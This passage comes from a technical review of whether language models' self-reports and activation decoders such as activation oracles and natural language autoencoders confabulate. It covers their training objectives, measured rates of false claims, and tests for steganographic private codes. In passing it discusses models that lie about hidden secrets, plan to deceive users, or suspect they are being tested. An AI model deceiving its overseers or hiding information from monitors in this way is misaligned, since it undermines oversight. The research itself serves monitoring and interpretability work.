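Even a true and grounded self-report may not be introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey sets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the model describes its internal state correctly.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the aspect of the state that it describes.
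- Internality: this influence doesn't pass through the model's own earlier output.
- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in this state, and doesn't just convert the state into words.

Internality excludes cases where a model infers from its own strange replies that a user has jailbroken it (tricked it into ignoring its safety training). The last criterion addresses the doubt about Claude's switch from soccer to rugby. In Lindsey's thought experiment, researchers stimulate neurons that make a model more likely to say "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it add "love". The answer is true and grounded, but it may not meet this criterion.

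Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it notices an injected thought, because steering it towards "love" doesn't by itself make it answer "yes". He accepts that this is only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies the same four criteria and goes somewhat further, reporting that models process information about their internal state, and regulate whether to express it, before they generate an answer.

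Accuracy and grounding apply unchanged to an outside decoder. Internality needs adapting, because a decoder can most easily answer by relying on the target's input text. The decoder must instead provide privileged information, which Li and colleagues define as information accessible from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. The metacognitive criterion doesn't apply, because a decoder is meant to translate a state directly into words.

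A self-report that fails only the last two criteria isn't a confabulation. The "love" answer is weak evidence of introspection, but the model didn't make it up.

Comșa and Shanahan define introspection less strictly, requiring only that a self-report be accurate and that a causal process link it to the state it describes. In their positive example, Gemini 1.0 Pro estimates its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. The model has no direct access to this setting. When run at a low temperature, it correctly estimated that its temperature was low, because its recent responses had been consistent and focused. Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection, although it would fail Lindsey's internality criterion.

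Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply with an analogy in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. If an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and later shows her the thermometer, she can correctly say whether she has a fever without introspecting. They propose a stricter definition, in which a model introspects only if its way of learning about its internal state is more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

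They also tested the temperature example on four GPT and Gemini models. Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when it asked for a "factual" one. In a second experiment, they were no more accurate about their own temperature than about that of other models, and no more accurate than chance. This experiment uses the same logic as Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outside observers. Since the answers followed the style the prompt asked for and hardly depended on the actual temperature, most of them were confabulations, including some of the correct ones.

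The thick definition is useful for deciding whether it is worth asking a model about itself. Its drawback as a test for confabulation is that the result depends on what outsiders can do. If someone built an accurate decoder that needed little compute, a self-report could stop counting as introspection without any change in the model.

### Lies, slips, hallucinations and omissions

Unlike a confabulation, a lie often depends on the truth. A model hiding a secret word will avoid different words depending on the secret, so its false answers are grounded, and a researcher might work out the secret from them. But a model that always says "I have no secret" gives the same answer whatever the secret is, so it would look like a confabulator in the grounding test. To call this answer a lie, a researcher would need evidence that the model represented the truth while it answered.

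Random error comes from the way software picks tokens. A model that usually answers "soccer" will occasionally answer "rugby", and a researcher can spot these errors by asking the question many times. Repetition helps less with confabulation, because the model may give the same default answer each time.

"Hallucination" usually means a model's false claims about the world, such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist. Confabulation, as used here, concerns claims about an internal state, so a sentence can be correct about the world and still be a confabulation about the model. For example, if a decoder states that Paris is the capital of France, and people take this as a description of what the target was thinking, it is a confabulation if the target wasn't thinking that, even though the statement is true.

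Vague reports create a different problem because they can hardly be false. "Something abstract, perhaps to do with communication" fits many states, and it would still fit after most changes to the activations. When a model claimed to detect a thought, Lederman and Mahowald classified its answer as naming the right concept, naming a wrong one, or being vague. Without the vague category, a decoder could appear to improve just by becoming less specific.

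Omission is also a separate failure from confabulation. Bernecker makes this distinction for human memory, calling forgetting an error of omission and confabulation an error of commission. A decoder that mentions the topic of a text but misses the target's plan to deceive the user has left something out without inventing anything. For someone monitoring the target, this may be more dangerous than a confabulation. Flat denials are harder to classify. When Lederman and Mahowald's models denied detecting an injected thought, their middle layers often favored "yes" much more strongly than they did without an injection. These models had some of the relevant information but didn't report it.

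### Checking claims against the input text

The working definition concerns whether a claim depends on the target's internal state, but studies of decoders often use the simpler test of whether the claim is false about the text the target was reading. That test is a reasonable substitute when a decoder invents a quotation or a character.

But a decoder can pass this check while revealing only that the target's activations encode the text. Li and colleagues gave a Llama model only the input text and a set of questions, such as which currency a country uses. It answered 64% correctly on average, the same as a trained decoder that worked from the activations. With Ministral, the model given only the text scored higher than the decoder, at 68% against 61%. The text also usually doesn't show whether the target suspected a test or had formed a plan.

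Checking a decoder's claims against the text can also make correct claims look like errors. If a researcher injects "bread" into the target's activation while the target processes a weather forecast, a decoder that mentions bread is describing the activation correctly, even though the forecast doesn't mention bread.

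## How decoders are trained and what the training leaves unchecked

Developers have no correct descriptions of activations to train a decoder on, so they reward measurable substitutes, such as correct answers about the target's text. A decoder can score well on any of these substitutes and still confabulate. The choice of substitute determines which false statements go unpenalized.

### Patchscopes and SelfIE

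The simplest decoders are ordinary language models with no extra training. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) ran a target model on one prompt and copied one of its activations. They then ran a model on a second prompt, inserted the activation at a placeholder's position in a chosen layer, and let the model continue. If the second prompt is "The capital of X is" and the activation inserted at X came from the name of a country, the model should name that country's capital. The second model can be the target itself or a more capable one. SelfIE (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) also injects activations into a model without training it for the task, as Karvonen and colleagues note.

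The results can be informative. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues decoded activations from the last word of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers, the output changed from "Great Britain" to "the Great Depression" and finally to Alexander the Great. Patchscopes significantly outperformed probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, on six of twelve tasks that required commonsense or factual knowledge, and did about as well on five of the other six.

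Without training, the model is neither rewarded for describing the activation correctly nor penalized for describing it wrongly. It writes a likely continuation of the second prompt. In the example of the capital, the activation might identify only the country, and the model would then add the capital from its own knowledge. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the insertion can add information, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the activation contained the answer. They can rule out only that the model looked back at the rest of the original text, which it never receives.

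An untrained model may also be unable to use the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a plain copy of the target model wrote nonsense when they inserted a later-layer activation where the model normally receives a token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents fine-tuning as the remedy for this mismatch.

### LatentQA

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a decoder on questions with known answers. They placed an instruction before a piece of conversation and asked a GPT model to write questions and answers about the instruction. They then inserted the target model's activations into a copy of that model and trained the copy to give those answers. In one example, the instruction asked for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The question was how the assistant engages the user, and the correct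 answer was that it presents such paradoxes, "sparking curiosity and deeper inquiry".

The training minimises the usual loss for language models:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q, h)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $h$ is the activations, and $a_t$ is the $t$-th token of the written answer. The loss is low when the decoder gives high probability to the words the GPT model wrote.

The abstract of *LatentQA* calls this dataset "pseudo-labeled". The answers describe the instruction, and they are correct about the activations only if the target represents the instruction as the answers imply. If the target ignored the instruction, the answer would stay the same, and training would reward the decoder for a false claim. The decoder also learns to add flourishes like the one about curiosity, which the GPT model wrote without access to any activations.

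The loss also determines what a decoder should do when the activation doesn't contain the answer. On average, the loss is lowest when the decoder's probabilities match the frequencies of the answers in the training data, given the question and the activation. If the activation has nothing to do with the answer, these frequencies depend on the question alone:

$$p(a \mid q, h) = P(a \mid q)$$

Suppose that 70% of the assistants in the training data have a formal tone and 30% a playful one. If an activation contains no trace of tone, the best possible decoder will answer "formal" 70% of the time and "playful" 30% of the time. These answers will all be specific, fluent confabulations. The decoder won't learn to answer "I can't tell" unless that response appears among the written answers in the training data.

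### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues kept some of this data and added two other kinds of task, for a total of about one million examples.

| Training task | Examples | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the words just before or after the activations | 600,000 | The text itself |
| Answer a yes-or-no question, for example about sentiment or tense | 336,000 | Existing labels for the text |
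| Answer a question about the target's instructions | 64,000 | The *LatentQA* dataset |

The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, one placeholder for each activation, and a question. At the oracle's layer 1, the researchers add the target's activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at each placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

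Pan and colleagues replaced the decoder's activation instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacing it at layer 1, activations grew about 100,000-fold during training.

Predicting nearby text is a useful training task because any document can supply examples. With the total fixed at 400,000 examples, an oracle trained with 60% of them on this task did better on most measures than one trained only on the other two tasks. But the task also trains the oracle to guess. One activation rarely preserves the exact wording of the surrounding text, so the oracle reduces its loss by writing the most likely wording. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to this training, which prepares an oracle to answer by paraphrasing nearby text.

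The yes-or-no tasks have a similar weakness. In one, the oracle must say whether a statement is true, and the label is the statement's actual truth value. Training therefore rewards the oracle for answering "no" to a false statement even if the target took it to be true.

None of these tasks directly rewards a correct answer to a question like "Does the model suspect a test?" or penalises a wrong one. Researchers have to hope that skills learned on the other questions carry over. Sometimes they do; for example, one oracle named the secret word in a game of Taboo. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and usually answer even when their confidence is low, because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

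The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an oracle asked whether a model took its user for a Russian speaker could give a plausible guess. A decoder that mentions Russian without being asked about it provides better evidence.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes two rules for choosing training questions. The activation should contain enough information to answer the question, and the oracle shouldn't be able to answer it by recovering the input text. Following these rules modestly but significantly reduced hallucination and vagueness.

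### The two halves of an NLA

A natural language autoencoder needs no questions or labels for its main stage of training, because the reward depends only on how well its second half rebuilds the activation.

The first half, the activation verbalizer, is a language model with the same architecture as the target. Its prompt asks for four or five short passages describing a vector and contains a placeholder token. The researchers scale the activation and insert it in place of the placeholder's embedding, the list of numbers that normally represents that token at the model's input. The inserted vector is usually much larger than a normal embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect its size helps it pass through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can use it. The verbalizer then writes its description, $z$, one token at a time.

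The second half, the activation reconstructor, has the same architecture but stops at layer $\ell$, the layer that the activation came from. It processes the description, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) converts its activation at the last token into a reconstruction, $\hat{h} = AR(z)$. The two halves train to minimise the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

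$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

The researchers scale all activations to length 1, so that large ones don't dominate the average. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

For example, suppose there are two activations, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the squared distance from each to the average is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. If the reconstructor returns $(0.8, 0.4)$ for the first and $(0.4, 0.8)$ for the second, each squared error is $0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2$, so the FVE is $1 - 0.2/0.5 = 0.6$.

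FVE gives more weight to whatever makes activations differ most. Suppose a target's suspicion that it is being tested accounts for 1% of the variance. Leaving it out of the reconstruction would lower the FVE by 0.01, and getting it exactly backwards would lower the FVE by about 0.04, because the error would be twice as large and FVE uses the squared error. Either loss would be easy to miss in a score of 0.7. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also notes that developers validate their released NLAs with the same quantity they trained them on. A high FVE therefore shows that the training worked as intended, but it isn't an independent test of the descriptions.

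### The warm start

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that training was unstable when both halves began as plain copies of the target. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE went up. They therefore added a warm start, a preliminary stage that teaches the verbalizer what a description should look like.

They cut a text off at a random point, recorded the target's activation at the last token, and gave Claude Opus 4.5 the text up to that point but not the activation. They asked Claude to name the features a language model would rely on most to predict what comes next, focusing on what the model must be "thinking about" at that point. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from Claude's answer.

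In one example, the text describes a purge of officials in sixteenth-century Korea and breaks off in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude wrote that the title had to be completed, which is hard to dispute. It also wrote that earlier quotations suggested the account of the next day's cabinet meeting would include dialogue. This is a sensible guess for a reader, but no one checked whether the target was predicting dialogue.

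Claude's task resembles that of the outside observers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, who were given a description of a situation and had to guess what would influence someone in it. The verbalizer learns to write such guesses as reports about a model's thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" to prepare the verbalizer for its eventual task, and that this introduces unknown biases.

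To limit these biases, the researchers used mostly ordinary text, which doesn't require Claude to speculate about what an AI assistant is thinking. Transcripts of earlier Claude models made up about 5% of the data. This is somewhat reassuring about the blackmail test, because guesses about web pages are unlikely to have taught the verbalizer to call a scenario staged. However, the researchers say they did not study the biases carefully.

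Two details of the prompt may also encourage confabulation. First, it invites Claude to include examples from the text, which Claude can copy accurately. The verbalizer has only one activation, and if that doesn't preserve the exact words, it can imitate Claude's style only by making up quotations. Second, the prompt recommends words like "often" and "typically" where the imagined model would be uncertain about what comes next. Claude isn't asked to indicate how sure it is of its own guesses, so a "typically" in the verbalizer's output doesn't mean the verbalizer is unsure of its description.

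The warm start rewards the verbalizer for matching Claude's words, even when they describe the target's thinking incorrectly. At the end of this stage, the FVE is usually around 0.3 to 0.4.

### Reinforcement learning

In an ordinary autoencoder, developers can calculate how a small change in the first half would affect the final error, and adjust it accordingly. They can't do this directly when a text made of separate tokens lies in between. The verbalizer therefore learns by trial and error, in steps that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set out as follows:

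1. Draw a batch of activations and have the verbalizer write several descriptions of each.
2. Update the reconstructor by ordinary regression, with the descriptions as inputs and the original activations as the correct outputs.
3. Update the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

The basic reward is the negative squared error, $r = -\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2$. In practice, the researchers use the negative logarithm of the error, though they don't consider the logarithm essential. They make both updates at the same time and hold the reconstructor fixed for scoring within each step.

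For open models, they use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each description with others of the same activation. In its standard form, it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose three descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. With the basic reward, the update makes the first less likely and the third more likely, and leaves the second roughly as likely as before. Now suppose all three contain the same false sentence, which raised each error by 0.1. Without it, the errors would have been 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the update would have been the same. Training therefore pushes the verbalizer to drop a false claim only if some of its descriptions leave the claim out.

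To keep the text readable, the researchers subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$\beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(AV \parallel AV_{\text{init}}\right)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the verbalizer's probabilities for each next word have moved from those it had after the warm start, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) set $\beta$ to 0.01 in an NLA for a small Qwen model. The penalty discourages gibberish, but it doesn't depend on whether the text is true. A false sentence in the style of Claude's guesses incurs little penalty, and an accurate description of an unusual state may incur more.

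The FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training steps, and the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated ended at 0.6 to 0.8. Training the NLA for Google's Gemma 3 27B from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 powerful processors.

### False statements that don't lower the reward

If a verbalizer consistently wrote "rugby" for soccer and "soccer" for rugby, the reconstructor could learn to swap them back, and the reconstruction would be just as good. The same is true of any reversible change $\pi$ to the descriptions, because the reconstructor can undo it:

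$$AR\left(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))\right) = AR(z)$$

Only the warm start and the readability penalty favour the ordinary meanings of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the reconstruction objective does not require a description to be related in meaning to the activation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* found that an NLA warm-started on deliberately false statements could reconstruct activations almost as well as a normal one.

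Training can also fail to penalise false statements if the reconstructor makes little use of them. An NLA's description typically ends with a passage about the last token the target processed. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that removing this passage makes reconstruction far worse, while removing the two passages before it makes hardly any difference. An NLA whose warm start included only these final passages reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the normal version. In *NLA explanations can be shortened*, a small penalty on length reduced descriptions by 28% with almost no effect on the FVE. Some of that reduction came from terser wording, so it doesn't mean that 28% of the content was useless. Even so, the broader statements about what the target is doing, which matter most to someone monitoring it, may have little effect on the reward.

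A verbalizer can also score well by inferring what text the target was reading. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the input text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA given the activations from those 12 positions reached about 0.8. The descriptions therefore helped, but a score in the 0.6s requires no information about the target's thinking beyond what a few words of text imply. *Can Activation Verbalizers Surface an Internal Chain of Thought?* (Hu and Greenblatt, 2026) found that real descriptions of activations from maths problems led to no better reconstructions than what a verbalizer could make up from a good guess at the problem and the target's answer.

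A verbalizer couldn't copy its whole input, because its descriptions are under 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word, but don't consist mostly of such quotes.

There is good evidence that reconstruction training makes descriptions more informative, at least at first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which they knew something the activation should contain, and scores improved during training for all three Claude models they studied. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. Bazzani and Mossing saw large improvements on all their tests in the first 100 rounds of training. Their NLAs then became worse at revealing when a book was written and at naming a plausible method for solving a maths problem, even though the reconstructions kept improving.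 Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the NLAs may have dropped these details in favour of others more useful to the reconstructor.

### Chalnev's version

Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar system. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* also trains the decoder and reconstructor together with GRPO, but it warm-starts the decoder on about 50,000 examples of *LatentQA* questions and prediction of nearby text. The decoder therefore never learns to imitate another model's guesses about the target's internal state. The readability penalty compares the decoder with the original language model instead of the warm-started decoder.

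The system's descriptions were specific enough to identify activations. Chalnev used the system to describe 1,000 activations, rebuilt each activation from its description, and checked which original was closest to the rebuilt version. It was the right one 95.7% of the time. But the descriptions were often wrong. For a text in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the decoder wrote that Sarah was giving away marbles. Since "a girl gives away some objects" distinguishes this text from most others, a reconstruction can be fairly accurate even when the description gets the girl and the objects wrong.

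The decoder did even worse on arithmetic. Chalnev took activations from just after expressions such as "4 * 7 =" and looked for the answer in the descriptions. For problems with two-digit answers, the decoder never gave the exact number. It mostly wrote common numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the answer was, as one would expect from the loss for *LatentQA*. A simple probe could read the first digit from the same activations 100% of the time, so the activations contained at least that part of the answer.

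Chalnev concludes that this kind of training rewards text that puts the reconstructor into a state similar to the target's, whether or not the text describes that state. The decoder might also finish solving a maths problem while writing its description, and a reader couldn't tell that the target hadn't finished solving it.

### Tests for a private code

The two halves of an NLA could in principle develop a private code, in which the choice or order of words carries information that a human reader wouldn't notice. Researchers call this steganography. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for it by changing the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. If the ordinary meaning of the text carries the information, changes that preserve that meaning should do little harm to the reconstruction.

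Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French caused only small drops in FVE, and the drops didn't grow during training. Rewriting the descriptions to be coherent and summarising them in two or three sentences caused much larger drops, which may have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't take this as clear evidence of a code, because both changes remove information.

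That explanation is reasonable, but the coherent rewrites removed claims that contradicted each other, and at least one claim in any contradictory pair must be false. If the reconstructor did worse without these claims, some false ones may have been helping it, although the rewrites could also have removed true claims. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, true claims mattered more to the reconstruction than false ones, and false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones. These averages were noisy, but they suggest that the training discourages irrelevant inventions more than inventions that fit the topic.

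An experiment with a rhyme provides the best evidence that the reconstructor relies on ordinary meanings. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbalizer's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, changed related words to match (such as "carrot" to "cheese"), and rebuilt an activation from each version. They then added the difference between the two to Claude's own activation. When the addition was strong enough, Claude stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked only about half the time. The switch to "mouse" and its rhyme would be surprising if "rabbit" and "mouse" were arbitrary signals in a code.

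None of this shows that a description is true. The description that mentioned the rabbit also contained the invented line about a white jacket. A consistent content error, such as "Sarah" for Alice, would pass the paraphrase and translation tests, because a French translation would still contain "Sarah".

### Where the confabulations could come from

Confabulation could enter at either stage of an NLA's training. The warm start teaches the verbalizer to write specific details that the activation may not contain, and reinforcement learning could then reward false details that help the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think reinforcement learning is less likely to encourage confabulation directly, because the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during that stage. The rate didn't fall either, even though true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. In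 the smaller NLA in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the share of true claims fell during reinforcement learning, so the larger models' results may not hold in general.

Chalnev's decoder invented details without the prompt about what a model is "thinking", which suggests that the prompt can't be the only cause. But both warm starts train a decoder to produce text with more detail than one activation probably holds. The decoder will learn to fill in the rest with likely details, and reconstruction training then only weakly discourages this.

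For the last 50 rounds of training, Bazzani and Mossing tried to discourage false claims by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare each description with the text before the activation and with four possible continuations of that text. Claude gave each description an accuracy score $s$ from 1 to 9, and the researchers added $\beta(s-5)/4$ to the reward. They chose this $\beta$, a separate constant, so that accuracy accounted for about half of the variation in reward. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate, but the NLA became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had injected into the target.

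Using the judge throughout training instead made the descriptions vague. One text announced a Korean language programme's event where the winner would receive Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA with the judge wrote only "likely university setting". Using the judge for only part of training mostly avoided this problem. In both versions, the judge could check claims only against text. Under its instructions, claims it can't check, including those about "the model's inner state", should "earn nothing and cost nothing".

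## False claims in decoder output: how many and of what kind

Researchers mostly measure how often a decoder confabulates by counting its false claims about the text the target was processing, because they can check those claims. In the NLAs they have examined, most claims about names, numbers and quotations are false or unsupported. But the errors are usually closely related to the subject of the text, and a decoder that gets every name wrong may still describe the subject correctly.

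### Themes, names and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on documents like those in pretraining data. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out the claims in each description that it could check against the document, judged whether they were true, and sorted them by specificity. Haiku was generally reliable, though it misclassified some claims.

According to figures that other researchers later published, 64% of the claims about a document's theme were true, compared with 28% of those naming an entity, such as a person, and 24% of those giving a detail, such as a quotation. Suppose a description makes one claim about the theme, two about entities and two about details. On average, fewer than two of the five will be true:

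$$0.64 + 2 \times 0.28 + 2 \times 0.24 = 1.68$$

One document concerned Korean historical records. The NLA made a claim about its theme, that it dealt with records of the Joseon dynasty, and a claim about an entity, that it mentioned Jungjong, a Joseon king. It also claimed falsely that the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the Korean title of the dynasty's official annals. That is a sensible guess for someone who knows the topic but hasn't seen the page. A patient with Korsakoff's syndrome makes a similar kind of error when describing an ordinary day at the office that didn't happen.

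The claim about the annals could still describe the activation correctly, because a model processing text about Korean records may well predict the title. The percentages measure only errors about the document, so the error rate for claims about the target's activations could be higher or lower.

Most of the false claims had some connection to the document. Deleting true claims made the reconstruction worse than deleting false ones did, but the difference was so noisy in individual transcripts that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the reconstructor a weak test of any single claim.

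True claims also recurred more often than false ones. The researchers ran the NLA on each document's last ten tokens and counted how many of the earlier descriptions repeated a claim from the final one. Neighbouring activations share much of their content, whereas the verbalizer may invent a different detail each time. But a claim can also recur because it is the verbalizer's default guess.

A decoder that gets many details wrong can still bring up a theme mostly where it is relevant. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude suspected a test, they found them in only 2 of 50 transcripts of real programming work, both about designing evaluations. In five transcripts where Claude answered an English prompt in another language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before Claude used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. Bazzani and Mossing collected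 cases where a Qwen model made up missing information in clerical tasks it couldn't complete. Some of the NLA's descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records". In transcripts without any fabrication, their judge saw signs of it only about 1% of the time.

### Rates in open models

NLAs for smaller models make more false claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four NLAs Anthropic released for open models and trained three of their own by the same method. A DeepSeek model split each description into claims and marked each as supported by the text, contradicted by it, or unsupported. This is a strict standard, because claims that merely go beyond the text also count against the NLA.

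| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Anthropic's NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims, NLA trained by Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | – | 81.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | – |

In one example, the text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA for Qwen correctly described a clause about someone's actual name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The last two resemble "Grizzell" enough to suggest that the activation preserved a trace of the spelling. The verbalizer seems to have turned this trace into complete names that look as definite as a correct one would.

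Even descriptions with so many errors can be informative. Lek and colleagues gave a judge only the description and asked which of ten passages came next in the original text. With Anthropic's NLAs, the judge chose correctly 97% to 99% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* similarly argues that a description with false claims can still help a monitor choose the right account of a model from several candidates, if its true claims distinguish that account from the others.

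Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction can test only whether a sentence carries enough information to pick out an activation. A sentence that passes this test may still be wrong about what the activation does.

Results differ on whether false claims become more common during training. In the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, whereas Lek and colleagues found that confabulation rose in all three of their models as reconstruction improved. They report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and an index of confabulation, but the index also includes writing defects, such as unfinished sentences. Their separate measures of confabulation rose by up to 11 percentage points. The difference from Opus could come from the size of the target, the length of training or the choice of judge,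 but no one has varied these one at a time.

### Carthage and the false warm start

An NLA learns to write descriptions by imitating Claude's guesses about what a model is thinking, so its false claims might come from those guesses. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by changing the guesses and keeping the rest of the training the same.

The researchers first added the same sentence to every guess: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." They chose this line, from the Roman senator Cato the Elder, because Qwen is very unlikely to hold this view. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with the sentence. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps, about 12% of the run.

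Next, they asked Claude to include a love of Carthage within each guess, so that it would be harder to separate from the rest. For example, Claude compared the momentum of an unfinished list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". This praise disappeared almost as quickly. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end, 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned it, neither with praise, and one of these referred to a college of that name.

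These results are mildly reassuring. A sentence that is the same for every activation gives the reconstructor no information and uses up space in a description of at most 150 tokens, so training creates pressure to remove it. But that pressure doesn't apply to a false claim that changes with the text.

In the third experiment, the researchers asked Claude to replace its guesses with related statements that were entirely false. One text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art. Claude wrote that they originated in fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. Claude failed to make everything false, and it almost always quoted the end of the text correctly (here, "wheat").

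| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims on 1,000 texts that the NLAs hadn't seen in training. The researchers call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text or the world, because they couldn't check whether it was true of Qwen's processing. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the NLA with the false start ended up making about a tenth as many plausible claims as the normal one, but reconstructed activations nearly as well.

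The normal NLA's results are at least as worrying, because its share of plausible claims fell by almost two thirds during the stage meant to make descriptions informative. Both NLAs also made similar errors. One test text, about strength training, broke off in the middle of the word "exercise". Both NLAs correctly reported the broken-off word, but the normal one described the text as marketing for exercise equipment for elderly and disabled people, and the other described it as a book about exercise.

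The researchers offer two explanations for how mostly false descriptions can produce good reconstructions. First, a few true elements may account for most of the reconstruction's accuracy. Claude's false guesses still quoted the last token, and the passage about this token affects the reconstruction far more than the other passages do. Second, the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese villages for Latin American crafts and something else for recipes, the reconstructor can infer the subject from the invented detail. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model trained on number sequences from another model picks up that model's preference for a particular animal.

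Both explanations could be true. A quick follow-up experiment gives some support to the second. The researchers trained an NLA to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of describing it. It was very bad at recovering the words, but after reinforcement learning it reached an FVE of 0.67. Given a passage by Aristophanes on what cities learn from their enemies, it made up a passage about friendship in the same solemn, old-fashioned style. But it ended with the right phrase, which would also fit the first explanation.

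All of these experiments used one small, fairly old model and trained the NLAs on 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used. A much larger share of the claims from the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 were true, even though its FVE was lower (0.61). A larger verbalizer might recover better after a false opening claim, but no one has tested this.

### What the false details do

The two explanations differ on whether false details help the reconstructor. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* describes a test of this on an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B, where about 90% of the specific claims had no support in the text. The experimenter rewrote 400 descriptions in two ways and measured how much the FVE fell. Swapping names, numbers and quotations for others of the same kind lowered it by 0.219 on average, while changing the topics and styles but keeping the specifics lowered it by 0.072. In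 one description, changing "Bing Maps" to "Stripe Payment" and Redmond to Austin ruined the reconstruction, while changing the context from geospatial to financial made almost no difference.

The post concludes that the false names carry most of the information. The test doesn't quite establish this, because it swapped the true specifics along with the false ones, and the 10% that were true may account for much of the loss. Still, a false name can be informative, as when Chalnev's decoder wrote "Sarah" for Alice.

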